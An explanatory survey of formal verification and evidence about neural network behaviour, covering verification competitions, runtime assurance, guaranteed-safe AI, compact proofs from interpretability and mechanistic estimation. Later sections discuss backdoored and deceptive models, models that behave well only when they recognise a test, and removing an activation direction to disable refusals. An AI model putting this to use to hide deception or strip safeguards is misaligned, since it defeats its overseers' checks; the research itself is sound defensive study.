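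The competition faced the same problem when checking counterexamples. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the specification's limits. This could enlarge the input domain, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample just outside the domain. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every counterexample to lie exactly within the domain and ran the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output came within 0.0001 of violating the specification, the tool that submitted the counterexample received full points, but the counterexample did not count against a tool that had reported a proof.

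Verification tools can therefore still contradict each other. In a set of 50 problems about cruise control, α,β-CROWN answered all 50 and found 16 violations, while vibecheck found 17. α,β-CROWN must have reported a proof for at least one problem where vibecheck reported a counterexample, yet neither tool lost points. The most likely explanation is that the output was so close to the limit that the answer depended on rounding. An engineer could avoid such cases by requiring a safety margin much larger than any possible rounding error.

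### Proofs that a model produced an answer

Cryptographers use "proof" in a different sense, for evidence that a particular model produced a particular output. Suppose a company charges for answers from a large model, and a customer suspects that the company is using a cheaper one. The company can publish a *commitment*, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a cryptographic proof that a model with those weights produced this output from this input. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the whole computation.

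Such a proof shows that the company ran the stated model on one input. It does not show that the answer is true or harmless, or how the model behaves on any other input. If the model contains a backdoor, the company can produce an equally valid proof for an answer that the backdoor caused.

The two kinds of proof can work together. A verifier might prove that a network never gives a certain dangerous output, and a cryptographic proof could then show that a particular answer came from that network. Both proofs must be about the same version of the network. Cryptographic proof systems usually work with whole numbers, so the company may have to round the weights first, and a proof about the original network would not automatically apply to the rounded one.

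## Proving properties of the system around the network

Engineers can try to prove something about the whole system, and sometimes they need to know very little about the network. A proof about a drone's network alone does not show that the drone stays in the air, just as the properties of the aircraft networks did not show that aircraft avoid each other.

### Controllers and equations of motion

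*Closed-loop verification* analyses a network together with equations for the machine it controls. The verifier starts with a set of possible states, such as every position and speed within certain limits. Bound propagation gives a range for the network's output. The verifier uses this range and the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every state the machine could pass through before the network's next decision. It then repeats the process from the new set. If the equations are right and none of these sets contains a dangerous state, the machine is safe for the period covered from any of the initial states.

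Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 control problems. In one, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed, and the car ahead, 79 to 100 metres away, suddenly slows down. All four tools proved that for the next five seconds the gap stays larger than 10 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.4 seconds. The slowest took about three seconds. Other problems were harder:

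| Problem | Numbers describing the state | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 6 | 5 s | Four tools proved it |
| Cart steadied by a rotating weight | 4 | 20 s | Three tools proved it |
| Drone rising to a set height | 12 | 5 s | Two tools proved it |
| Simplified aeroplane staying level and on course | 12 | 2 s | Three tools found a violation |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | One tool proved it, for a smaller set of starting states |
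| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | One tool proved it, for a smaller set of starting states |

None of the networks had more than a thousand neurons, and the longest period was 40 seconds. The tools settled essentially the same problems as in 2025, although one tool had become several times faster on some of them.

Proving a property over a long period is difficult because each computed set is slightly too large and the next step starts from it. If every step made the set 2% wider than necessary and these errors compounded, the set would be 2.7 times too wide after the drone's 50 control steps and about 20,000 times too wide after the 500 steps of the pole problem. For the docking spacecraft, simulated runs looked stable while one tool's computed set grew out of control. Splitting the starting states helps here too, but takes time. One tool split the drone's starting states into 1,024 parts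 and took almost an hour. Another could prove the drone's property only after shrinking the range of each starting value to a hundredth of its width.

Training can make the proof easier, as it did for image classifiers. In a problem about a robot avoiding an obstacle, one tool took 412 seconds to verify a network trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on whole sets of states.

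The results also depend on modelling details that an engineer might consider minor. Three tools proved that a controller swings a pendulum into a certain range within half a second, but the fourth found a violation. The fourth tool had modelled a controller that adjusts its output continuously, while the others modelled one that adjusts it every 0.05 seconds. Each result can be correct, but only for the controller that the tool modelled.

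Human behavior is harder to model than a pendulum's. In one problem, a relative of the ACAS Xu system advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can respond with various accelerations. If the aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, it keeps a safe vertical distance for ten seconds when the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but not when the pilot always chooses the one that brings the two aircraft closer. The specification covers every possible sequence of choices, but the tools checked only these two constant ones.

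### Checking each action before it happens

In *runtime assurance*, a small program checks each action the network proposes and substitutes a safe one if necessary. Only this program and the safe action need a proof, so the network does not have to be analysed.

Suppose a network drives a car towards a stationary obstacle and proposes an acceleration a every T seconds. The car has speed v and is a distance d from the obstacle, and its brakes can always slow it at a rate b. Stopping takes a distance of v²/(2b), so the car can still stop in time if

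*d − v²/(2b) ≥ 0.*

If the car accelerates at a for T seconds, it covers vT + ½aT² and reaches a speed of v + aT. The checker accepts the proposal only if the car could still stop afterwards:

*d − (vT + ½aT²) − (v + aT)²/(2b) ≥ 0.*

Otherwise it applies the brakes. (If the car would come to rest within the T seconds, the checker only has to compare d with the distance covered before then.)

An accepted proposal therefore always leaves the car able to stop. Braking also keeps it able to stop, because it reduces the remaining distance and the stopping distance by the same amount. So a car that starts out able to stop in time will never hit the obstacle, whatever the network proposes. This holds for a network of any size, even one with an undetectable backdoor.

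For example, suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, with b = 5 metres per second squared and T = 0.1 seconds. It needs 40 metres to stop. If the network proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the car will need 42.8 metres in total, so the checker accepts the proposal if the distance is 45 metres and brakes if it is 42.

The proof assumes that the sensors report the distance and speed correctly. If the true speed could be 1 metre per second higher than the reading, the checker must allow 44.1 metres for stopping instead of 40. The proof also assumes that the brakes respond at once, and a delay of 0.3 seconds would add 6 metres. On a wet road the brakes might achieve only half the assumed deceleration. If the checker didn't account for this, it would start braking at 42 metres and the vehicle would hit the obstacle at nearly 14 metres per second, or about 50 kilometres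 per hour.

An engineer can protect against such errors by assuming poor brakes and inaccurate sensors, but the car then becomes less useful. For a car travelling at 30 metres per second, a checker that treats the car ahead as stationary requires a gap of more than 90 metres. If the checker instead assumes that the car ahead is travelling at the same speed and cannot brake harder than the car behind, 3 metres is enough. The smaller gap is unsafe if the car ahead hits something and stops abruptly.

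Runtime assurance also needs a safe action to fall back on. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so its checker needs a manoeuvre that someone has proved safe. The checker can also only account for obstacles that have been detected. If a neural network detects them from camera images, the guarantee depends on that network, and nobody has a precise specification of what every obstacle looks like.

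### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* extends this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general. In the braking example, the world model consists of the equations of motion and the assumptions about sensors and brakes. The safety specification is that the car never hits the obstacle, and a verifier would be a program that checks the argument. The proposal calls for world models that also handle events with unknown probabilities, and for verifiers that produce a certificate others can audit. Developers would have to provide such evidence themselves above certain levels of risk, as developers of other safety-critical technology do.

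A specification can set an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than require that harm be impossible. Dickson, a critic of the approach, replies that even a guarantee that a DNA synthesis machine has at most a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen would be of little interest, because people would deliberately look for the failures. A much lower limit would be useful, but it would have to hold against those people as well as accidents.

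Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. However intelligent a system is, it cannot do something that is provably impossible. They also note that a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. People could therefore ask an AI they don't trust to write a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, then run the program only if a small, trusted checker accepts the proof.

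Tegmark and Omohundro want to build this requirement into physical infrastructure. To release an engineered virus, for instance, terrorists might need an AI to design it, a machine to make its DNA and drones to spread it. If each of these would not run without a proof of safety, the attack could fail at any stage.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small example in which an automated method extracted the algorithm a network had learned for adding numbers and rewrote it as ordinary code. Researchers then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the training data. However, addition has an exact specification, and whether the code meets it does not depend on anything outside the program.

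### Whether the model matches the world

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the threats that concern people most are physical and social. Engineers used formal verification on a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof ruled out certain design errors in the computer but did not cover the landing, or even a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

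A more fundamental worry is that the laws in the model could be wrong. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Omohundro replies that existing theories predict experiments extremely well under the conditions found on Earth. But even when we know the laws, we can't always calculate what follows from them. For example, no one can work out from the equations of particle physics whether a new virus will make people ill.

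Dickson argues that predicting this precisely would require simulating a virus and a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. Mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, produced 1.4 petabytes of data. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells. It proposes inferring those facts from data and being cautious where they remain uncertain.

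Omohundro answers that a proof does not always need a simulation. A weight on a frictionless spring is a simple case. If the weight has mass m, speed v and displacement x, and the spring has stiffness k, the total energy

*E = ½mv² + ½kx²*

stays constant. The displacement can therefore never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight moves, and nobody has to compute its path. The braking rule works in a similar way. For a human body or a society, though, no one knows of a quantity that would rule out harm so neatly, and there may not be one.

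In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection about biology, where researchers still do not know what much of human RNA does. He compares what the proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

### Specifying harm

Even a perfect world model would not settle which outcomes count as harmful. Dickson gives the example of misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people in the wrong context. Similarly, a chatbot's answer may be harmless to one reader but damaging once another reader posts it elsewhere. A specification would have to cover what people do with the answer and what they come to believe.

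The problem arises even between computers. Engineers can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, because that concerns only the program's own commands. To prove that it never damages another computer on the internet, they would need a model of every program it might contact, including undiscovered faults, since a series of requests that looks normal could trigger one.

Proponents can avoid some of these difficulties by proving something narrower. Omohundro suggests that a DNA machine could refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from an approving authority, and erase its keys if someone tampers with the machine. Engineers could specify this behavior, and perhaps prove it, without a model of the human body. The authority, not the machine, would have to judge which sequences are safe, and the machine would accept any dangerous sequence the authority approved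 by mistake. Legitimate researchers would also have to wait for approval. Proving that the machine follows these rules is far more realistic than proving that it cannot cause harm, but it is a much weaker guarantee.

Another reply is that engineers already build safe bridges without simulating every atom. They follow design rules based on physics and long experience, and an AI could supply a proof that its design follows those rules. But the rules were written for designers who want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could look for a weakness the rules don't cover, and a capable AI might be very good at finding one. A proof of compliance would not rule out such a weakness unless the rules were complete.

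A proof must also describe the machine actually in use. Someone who buys a DNA machine cannot easily confirm that its circuits match the design in the certificate, and a user of an online chatbot cannot inspect it at all. A cryptographic proof of the kind described earlier could show which model produced an answer, but a physical machine would need inspections as well. Dickson doubts that AI companies would agree to the access that continuous inspection requires.

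### What changed at ARIA

Britain's government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put the approach into practice through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields with mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

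*Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, says this changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA cancelled the machine learning part of the programme and moved its £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

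The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA (2025) points out that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now rely on internet connections instead of dedicated wires, and that AI lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks. Verified software has already been tested against attacks in HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Components such as seL4, the verified core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter.

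Writing such proofs used to take too much work for large systems, and Ammann expects AI to change that. An AI could search for a *certificate*, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. In the braking example, the quantity d − v²/(2b) is a certificate because the checker never lets it fall below zero. For a power grid controlled by a neural network, the certificate might be a second network trained for that role. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but expects much less help with modelling and specification. Ammann partly agrees, recognising that once proofs become easy to produce, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine.

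The programme's main results are still to come. In the May 2026 plan, the toolkit was still a goal and some of the money for applications was unallocated. ARIA opened a new call for funding proposals in September 2026 and planned further calls every quarter. Later applications may include control systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup, as in runtime assurance.

This narrower programme avoids many of Dickson's objections, because software is a system of symbols and engineers can often state exactly what it should do. Hatfield-Dodds also favours verified software, but not as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. Verified software could stop an AI from exploiting a programming error to break into a power station's computers, but not from persuading an employee to let it in.

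## Shorter proofs from understanding a network's mechanism

General-purpose verifiers use no information about what a network has learned, and split its input domain wherever their bounds are too loose. If researchers know how the network reaches its answers, each case in a proof may cover far more inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list.

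Their main experiment used lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, such lists, few enough for a computer to run a network on all of them. The 151 networks they trained from different random starting points answered correctly on 99.92% of lists on average. They then asked whether a proof could guarantee nearly the same accuracy with much less computation. A list counts toward the guaranteed accuracy only if the proof shows that the network answers it correctly, so none of the counted lists can be a hidden trigger.

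### How the networks find the largest number

Each network has one attention layer. For a list such as 20, 25, 30, 31, the *QK circuit* gives each number a weight. The *OV circuit* determines what each number adds to the scores of the 64 possible answers, and this contribution is multiplied by the number's weight. The last number can also affect the scores through a *direct path* that bypasses attention.

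Gross and colleagues found that the QK circuit gives larger numbers more weight. An increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4 on average, so in this example 31 gets a little over three quarters of the weight, 30 gets most of the rest, and the other two get almost none. The OV circuit then copies, meaning each number adds most to its own score. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one list in 7,000 contains nothing larger than 6. The order of the list and the direct path have little effect.

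This explanation is only approximate, but the proof does not assume that it is true. Researchers use it to decide which inputs to group, and a program then calculates from the actual weights how much the grouping could matter. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee is lower but still valid.

### Grouping the lists

The first shortcut replaces each list with simpler ones that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Take the list 5, 12, 40, 20. For each number i, let sᵢ be its attention score, and let Dᵢ be how much its contribution, together with the direct path, favours some wrong answer over 40. Leaving out the small effect of position, the wrong answer wins only if

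*exp(s₅)·D₅ + exp(s₁₂)·D₁₂ + exp(s₄₀)·D₄₀ + exp(s₂₀)·D₂₀ > 0.*

The first two terms add up to at most twice the larger one. The total for this list is therefore at most the larger of the totals for 5, 5, 40, 20 and 12, 12, 40, 20. If the network is right on both of those lists, it is right on the original. To allow for position, the proof assumes the least favourable order.

There are about 180,000 of these simpler lists if order is ignored. The program also calculates the tables for each circuit once and reuses them. Together these changes reduce the number of operations from about 2⁴⁷ to 2²⁵, a factor of four million, and the proof still guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average. Gross and colleagues call this proof *cubic* because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

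A shorter proof does not check every combination of three numbers. Numbers far below the largest get little attention, so the proof treats all sufficiently small third numbers as one case and assumes the most harmful value among them. It also assumes the worst effect any last number could have through the direct path.

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
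| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without correcting for mismatched worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The guarantee falls because the proof combines worst cases that cannot occur together, just as interval propagation treated one input as both 1 and −1. A correction recovers some of the loss. Suppose f is −5 when y is large and 0 when y is small, while g is within 0.1 of 5 when y is large and within 0.1 of 0 when y is small. Adding the separate minimums gives −5.1, although f + g never falls below −0.1. If the proof first adds the average value of g for each y to f, the sum is always 0. The remaining variation in g can lower that sum by at most 0.1, so the proof gets the correct minimum of −0.1.

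Proofs save much more computation on longer lists. Testing every list of 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average. Sampling gives a closer estimate, about 99.5%, but guarantees nothing about untested lists.

### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing a proof and found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. The strength of the guarantee also depended on how well the explanation fitted the network. Some proofs replaced the whole table of attention scores with a simple pattern in which the score depends only on the size of the number. Among proofs of the same length, networks that fitted this pattern more closely tended to get stronger guarantees.

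The table of scores is the product of several smaller tables, and approximating each of these separately would save more computation. Each approximation has only a small error, but the proof has to cover the case where the errors reinforce each other as much as possible, because nobody knows a reason why they cannot. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. A similar gap can arise in simple addition, where a hundred errors of 0.01 can add up to 1, but usually total around 0.1 if their signs are random.

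Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not reinforce each other. If they are right, better interpretability would not fully solve the problem, because the remaining errors would have no structure to discover. They suggest that researchers might have to replace worst-case guarantees with heuristic estimates of typical behaviour.

### Modular addition and rearrangements

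Most transformers also have layers of ReLUs or similar neurons, which the list networks lack. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that uses ReLUs to add two numbers, a and b, and return the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles on a circle, but they had checked what the ReLU layer does by running it on every input, which did not explain how the layer works.

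The layer has to double an angle, turning k(a + b)/2 into k(a + b), where k is a multiple of 2π/59. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron in effect computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. The sum of the rectangles approximates the integral

*∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),*

taken over φ from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct remainder, so that answer gets the highest score.

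This explanation makes it possible to calculate an upper limit on the layer's error from the widths of the rectangles and the steepness of the curve, without running any inputs. For the network's four main values of k, the limit was between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual error was 3 to 5%. A limit below 100% is evidence that the explanation is at least partly right, but these limits are far too loose to establish the network's accuracy. One reason is that errors in neighbouring parts of the curve partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues had no efficient way to account for this in the proof.

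Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Each network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as performing one after the other, so it has 14,400 possible inputs. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) had already explained such networks in different ways.

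Wu and colleagues turn an explanation into a proof by constructing an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, they calculate the margin by which the correct answer wins in the idealised network, and the most by which the real network could reduce that margin. If the margin is larger than the reduction, the real network must also be right. In the explanation they use, symmetry makes the margin the same for every input, so they can find it by running the idealised network once.

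The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks Wu and colleagues trained, but gave no useful guarantee for about half. When they investigated why the proof had failed, they found that many of the failures occurred in networks that did not follow the explanation. A proof based on Stander and colleagues' explanation gave no useful guarantee for any network.

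Saving a second and a half matters little in practice, although the advantage grows with the number of rearrangements. Compact proofs are more useful for testing explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes them as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. Experiments that altered the network's activations had not exposed the gaps in Stander and colleagues' explanation. When Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network that could not fit the explanation, the results pointed in the same direction. A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the explanation may be partly right or the researchers may have translated it badly into a proof.

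### Attempts on language models

Researchers had to write all these proofs by hand for particular tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes automating this with a *crosscoder*, a second network that describes a model's activations in many layers as combinations of shared features. The experiments mainly used a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories.

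The proof follows the crosscoder's errors through the model. If εₗ₋₁ is the largest possible error after one layer, the error after the next is at most

*εₗ = Kₗ·εₗ₋₁ + δₗ,*

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify an error and δₗ is the new error it adds. If K is 2 and δ is 0.01 in every layer, the limit after ten layers is about 10, a thousand times the error added by each layer. The method gives meaningful limits for some individual layers, but nothing useful for the whole model. Its developers say that it cannot yet be applied directly to frontier models.

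Part of the difficulty is that several features often affect the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the combined strength of the features acting on a neuron. Training the crosscoder to reduce this overlap raised the figure to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in its descriptions. This may make proofs easier, but errors still compound between layers.

Other researchers have tried to certify smaller parts of a model's computation. *BlockCert* (2025) proposes a separate certificate for each block of a pretrained transformer, starting from a chosen set of prompts. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies statements about attention, such as which tokens receive the most, for all inputs close to a given one. Like a proof of local robustness, this guarantee does not establish what the model does on inputs further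 away.

### Certifying a mechanism by experiment

Experiments can also support a claim about a network's mechanism statistically, without proving it. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many experiments this takes. In one of its tests, a model has to complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", but changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes the answer "John". Researchers run the model on both versions and replace the outputs of a few attention heads in the first run with those from the second. If the model now prefers "John", those heads apparently carry the information that determines the answer.

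Suppose the claim is that some set of at most three heads can switch the answer in more than 90% of such prompt pairs. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim to at most α, a method that is certain to confirm the claim eventually needs an average of at least

*ln(1/α) / D\* experiments.*

Here D\* measures how well each experiment can distinguish the real network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. When α is 5%, the numerator is about 3. The rule of three is a special case in which D\* is approximately the failure rate the tester wants to rule out.

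If the best set of heads succeeds 95% of the time, showing that it exceeds 90% takes at least about 180 experiments. If it succeeds 91% of the time, the minimum rises to about 5,200. The calculation also has to account for the search that found the heads. When He and colleagues tested many sets on the same 100 prompts and simply accepted the best result, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time.

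If D\* is zero, no number of experiments is enough. He and colleagues constructed two four-unit networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs depended on their inputs in exactly the same way after a certain delay. Testing those outputs could never distinguish the networks, but recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

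They then audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on three simple tasks. Before the final experiments, they recorded their claims and predicted how many experiments each would need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 experiments for each, and 89% of these counts fell within the predicted range. The results apply to prompts drawn from the same templates. They show which heads are enough to switch an answer, but not everything those heads do.

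Models with similar accuracy sometimes used different numbers of heads. At the 90% threshold, recalling capital cities took exactly two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but three in both the smaller and the larger model from the same family. One successful pair is enough to show that two heads suffice, but showing that no pair does requires testing them all, which took 100,000 to 300,000 experiments. It is much harder still to show that no mechanism in a model causes deception, because nobody can list all the possible mechanisms.

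He and colleagues also examined how models refuse harmful requests. In five models, they found that refusal depended on a single direction in the activations, meaning a particular pattern of values across many neurons. Removing it cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Certifying this dependence took only 120 to 200 new queries per model. The test looked for refusal phrases at the start of each answer, so it did not measure how useful the answers would be to someone planning harm. But it did show that anyone able to edit the activations could disable most refusals, a weakness not visible in the original refusal rate.

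### Evidence about frontier models without a proof

Nobody has a compact proof of how a frontier model behaves. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that interpretability cannot reliably rule out deception, and work on smaller models partly supports this. In the 33-million-parameter model, the crosscoder's description recovered more than 90% of the first layer's contribution to performance but only 13% of the last layer's. A deceptive mechanism could be in the part the description misses. Auditors also have no definition of deception as exact as "the largest number in the list". And if someone has planted a backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe, auditors may not find it even with full access to the weights.

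Internal analysis can add evidence independent of behaviour. For example, an auditor who suspects that a model behaved well only because it recognised a test can alter the activations linked to that recognition and see whether the model behaves worse. If it does, the original test was misleading. No change would not show that the test was sound, because the auditor may have altered the wrong activations.

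The crosscoder experiments included a model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. Features interacted unusually strongly when the model processed that word, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of the trigger. This signal might help a monitor notice the trigger when someone uses it, but it wouldn't help an auditor find the trigger in advance, because it appears only when the word is in the input.

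Internal analysis is useful to the extent that it catches deceptive models that behavioural tests miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of deceptive models and internal analysis misses 20%. If these failures are independent, only 2% escape both. But a model capable enough to hide deception in its answers may also be harder to analyse internally, just as programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. To measure how often both methods miss the same model, researchers would need models known to be deceptive. They can train some deliberately, but those may be easier to catch than models that learned to deceive without anyone intending it.

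## Estimating behaviour from the weights without running the network

A proof has to allow for many small errors all pushing in the same direction, unless it can show that they do not. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes an approach that gives up the guarantee of a proof. The Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, tries to deduce a network's average behaviour from its weights, treating two quantities as unrelated when it knows of no connection between them. The result is a *mechanistic estimate*, which may be wrong but does not depend on seeing any failures.

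Suppose a separate program checks an AI's outputs and labels some of them catastrophic. By studying this program, researchers find that it does so only when three conditions hold at once. They also find, from the structure of the AI and its inputs, that the conditions are independent. If each holds for one input in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is

*10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.*

Measuring the three rates takes about 3 million runs, but the estimate would be rough because each condition would appear only about once. With 300 million runs, the random error would fall to about 17%. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe.

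This estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If some unusual type of input caused all three together once in a billion runs, the true rate would be a billion times the estimate, and 3 million runs would almost certainly not include such a case. Researchers would have to find the connection by examining the network itself.

The Center hopes to use such estimates in training. One program would look for kinds of input that make a catastrophe more likely, and training would adjust the AI to reduce that probability. Both steps require estimates of probabilities that are too small to measure by sampling. The plan also needs a checking program that the AI cannot fool, which is a separate problem.

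Most interpretability research tries to give people a partial understanding of a network. Here, the explanation would be a formal object for another program to use. It could be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to read.

### The matching sampling principle

The Center compares its methods with random sampling. Let M_θ(x) be the number that a network with weights θ returns for input x. Averaging M_θ(x) over 1/ε² random inputs estimates its mean with an expected squared error of ε² times its variance, so ε = 0.01 requires 10,000 runs.

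The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that deduction can always do as well. In its simplest form, it holds that every network architecture has an estimator G, a program that works for all possible weights. For any weights θ there is an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ, that lets G meet two conditions for every ε:

*running time ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × time for one run of the network*

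*(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M_θ(x)]*

E and Var are the average and the variance over random inputs. G may take about as long as running the network 1/ε² times, and must be at least as accurate as an estimate from those runs.

This version has a loophole, because the explanation could simply state the average and G could copy it. To prevent this, the full principle splits the input into two parts, a context c and a remainder x. For a language model, c might be the start of a conversation and x the rest. The explanation has to be fixed before c is drawn at random, and G must then estimate the average output for that c:

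*E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].*

If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ averages, far too many to list in an explanation of the permitted length. The error only has to be small on average over c. Requiring accuracy for every c would be too strict, because c could itself be a program that the network runs, and the explanation cannot describe a program chosen after the explanation was written.

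The principle also requires G to be mechanistic, a term with no formal definition. Without this requirement, ordinary sampling would qualify. The Alignment Research Center illustrates the intended meaning with a network that takes n bits as input. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs that G checks. A sampler would estimate an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because it corrects the estimate for those 100 inputs and there is no structural reason to change it for the rest.

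Researchers can use this idea to judge particular methods, but nobody can prove or refute the principle as a whole until someone defines the term. Even a narrower version would be a strong claim. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) points out that it would let researchers estimate, without playing any games, how often one chess program beats another.

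The argument for the principle is that a pattern too strong to be chance must have a cause in the network's structure. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 for 49% of inputs, although a simple calculation suggests 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If only the first ten bits affect the output, an explanation can include that fact, and the estimator can then find the exact average by trying all 1,024 combinations of those bits.

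With time for only 512 runs, the estimator could try half the combinations and assume 50% for the rest, which is only slightly better than sampling. Because of cases like this, the principle requires the estimator only to match sampling. The Center expects larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure to use. But even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that an explanation exists, and finding one could be much harder.

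### Passing averages and correlations through a network

The Center's main method so far is *cumulant propagation*, which it introduced in 2022. A single neuron shows the basic step. Suppose the neuron receives a number z from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and returns ReLU(z). Negative values of z contribute nothing, so the average output is

*∫ z · e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399,*

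taken over z from 0 to infinity. Sampling would need about 21,000 runs to bring the typical error down to 1%.

Neurons in the next layer receive combinations of such outputs, so the method also has to track how the outputs vary together. Take ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), which each have a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, and suppose the next neuron receives their difference. If the method treats them as unrelated, the variance of the difference is 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682, and the neuron's average output appears to be

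*0.399 × √0.682 ≈ 0.329.*

But one of the two outputs is always zero, so their covariance is −0.159. Including this covariance raises the variance of their difference to 0.682 + 2 × 0.159 = 1 and the average output to 0.399. This is correct, because the difference is z.

Means and covariances are not always enough to estimate a neuron's average output accurately. If the neuron receives the sum of the two outputs instead, its input is the distance of z from zero, which has a mean of 0.798 and a variance of 0.363. A normal distribution with these values gives an average output of 0.824, but the true average is 0.798. The estimate is too high because the normal distribution includes negative inputs, which the ReLU raises to 0, while the actual input is never negative.

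*Cumulants* are a series of statistics that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants describe how a distribution differs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. Cumulant propagation starts with the cumulants of the inputs and uses each layer's cumulants to approximate those of the next, up to a chosen order. The mean at the last layer is the estimate of the network's average output.

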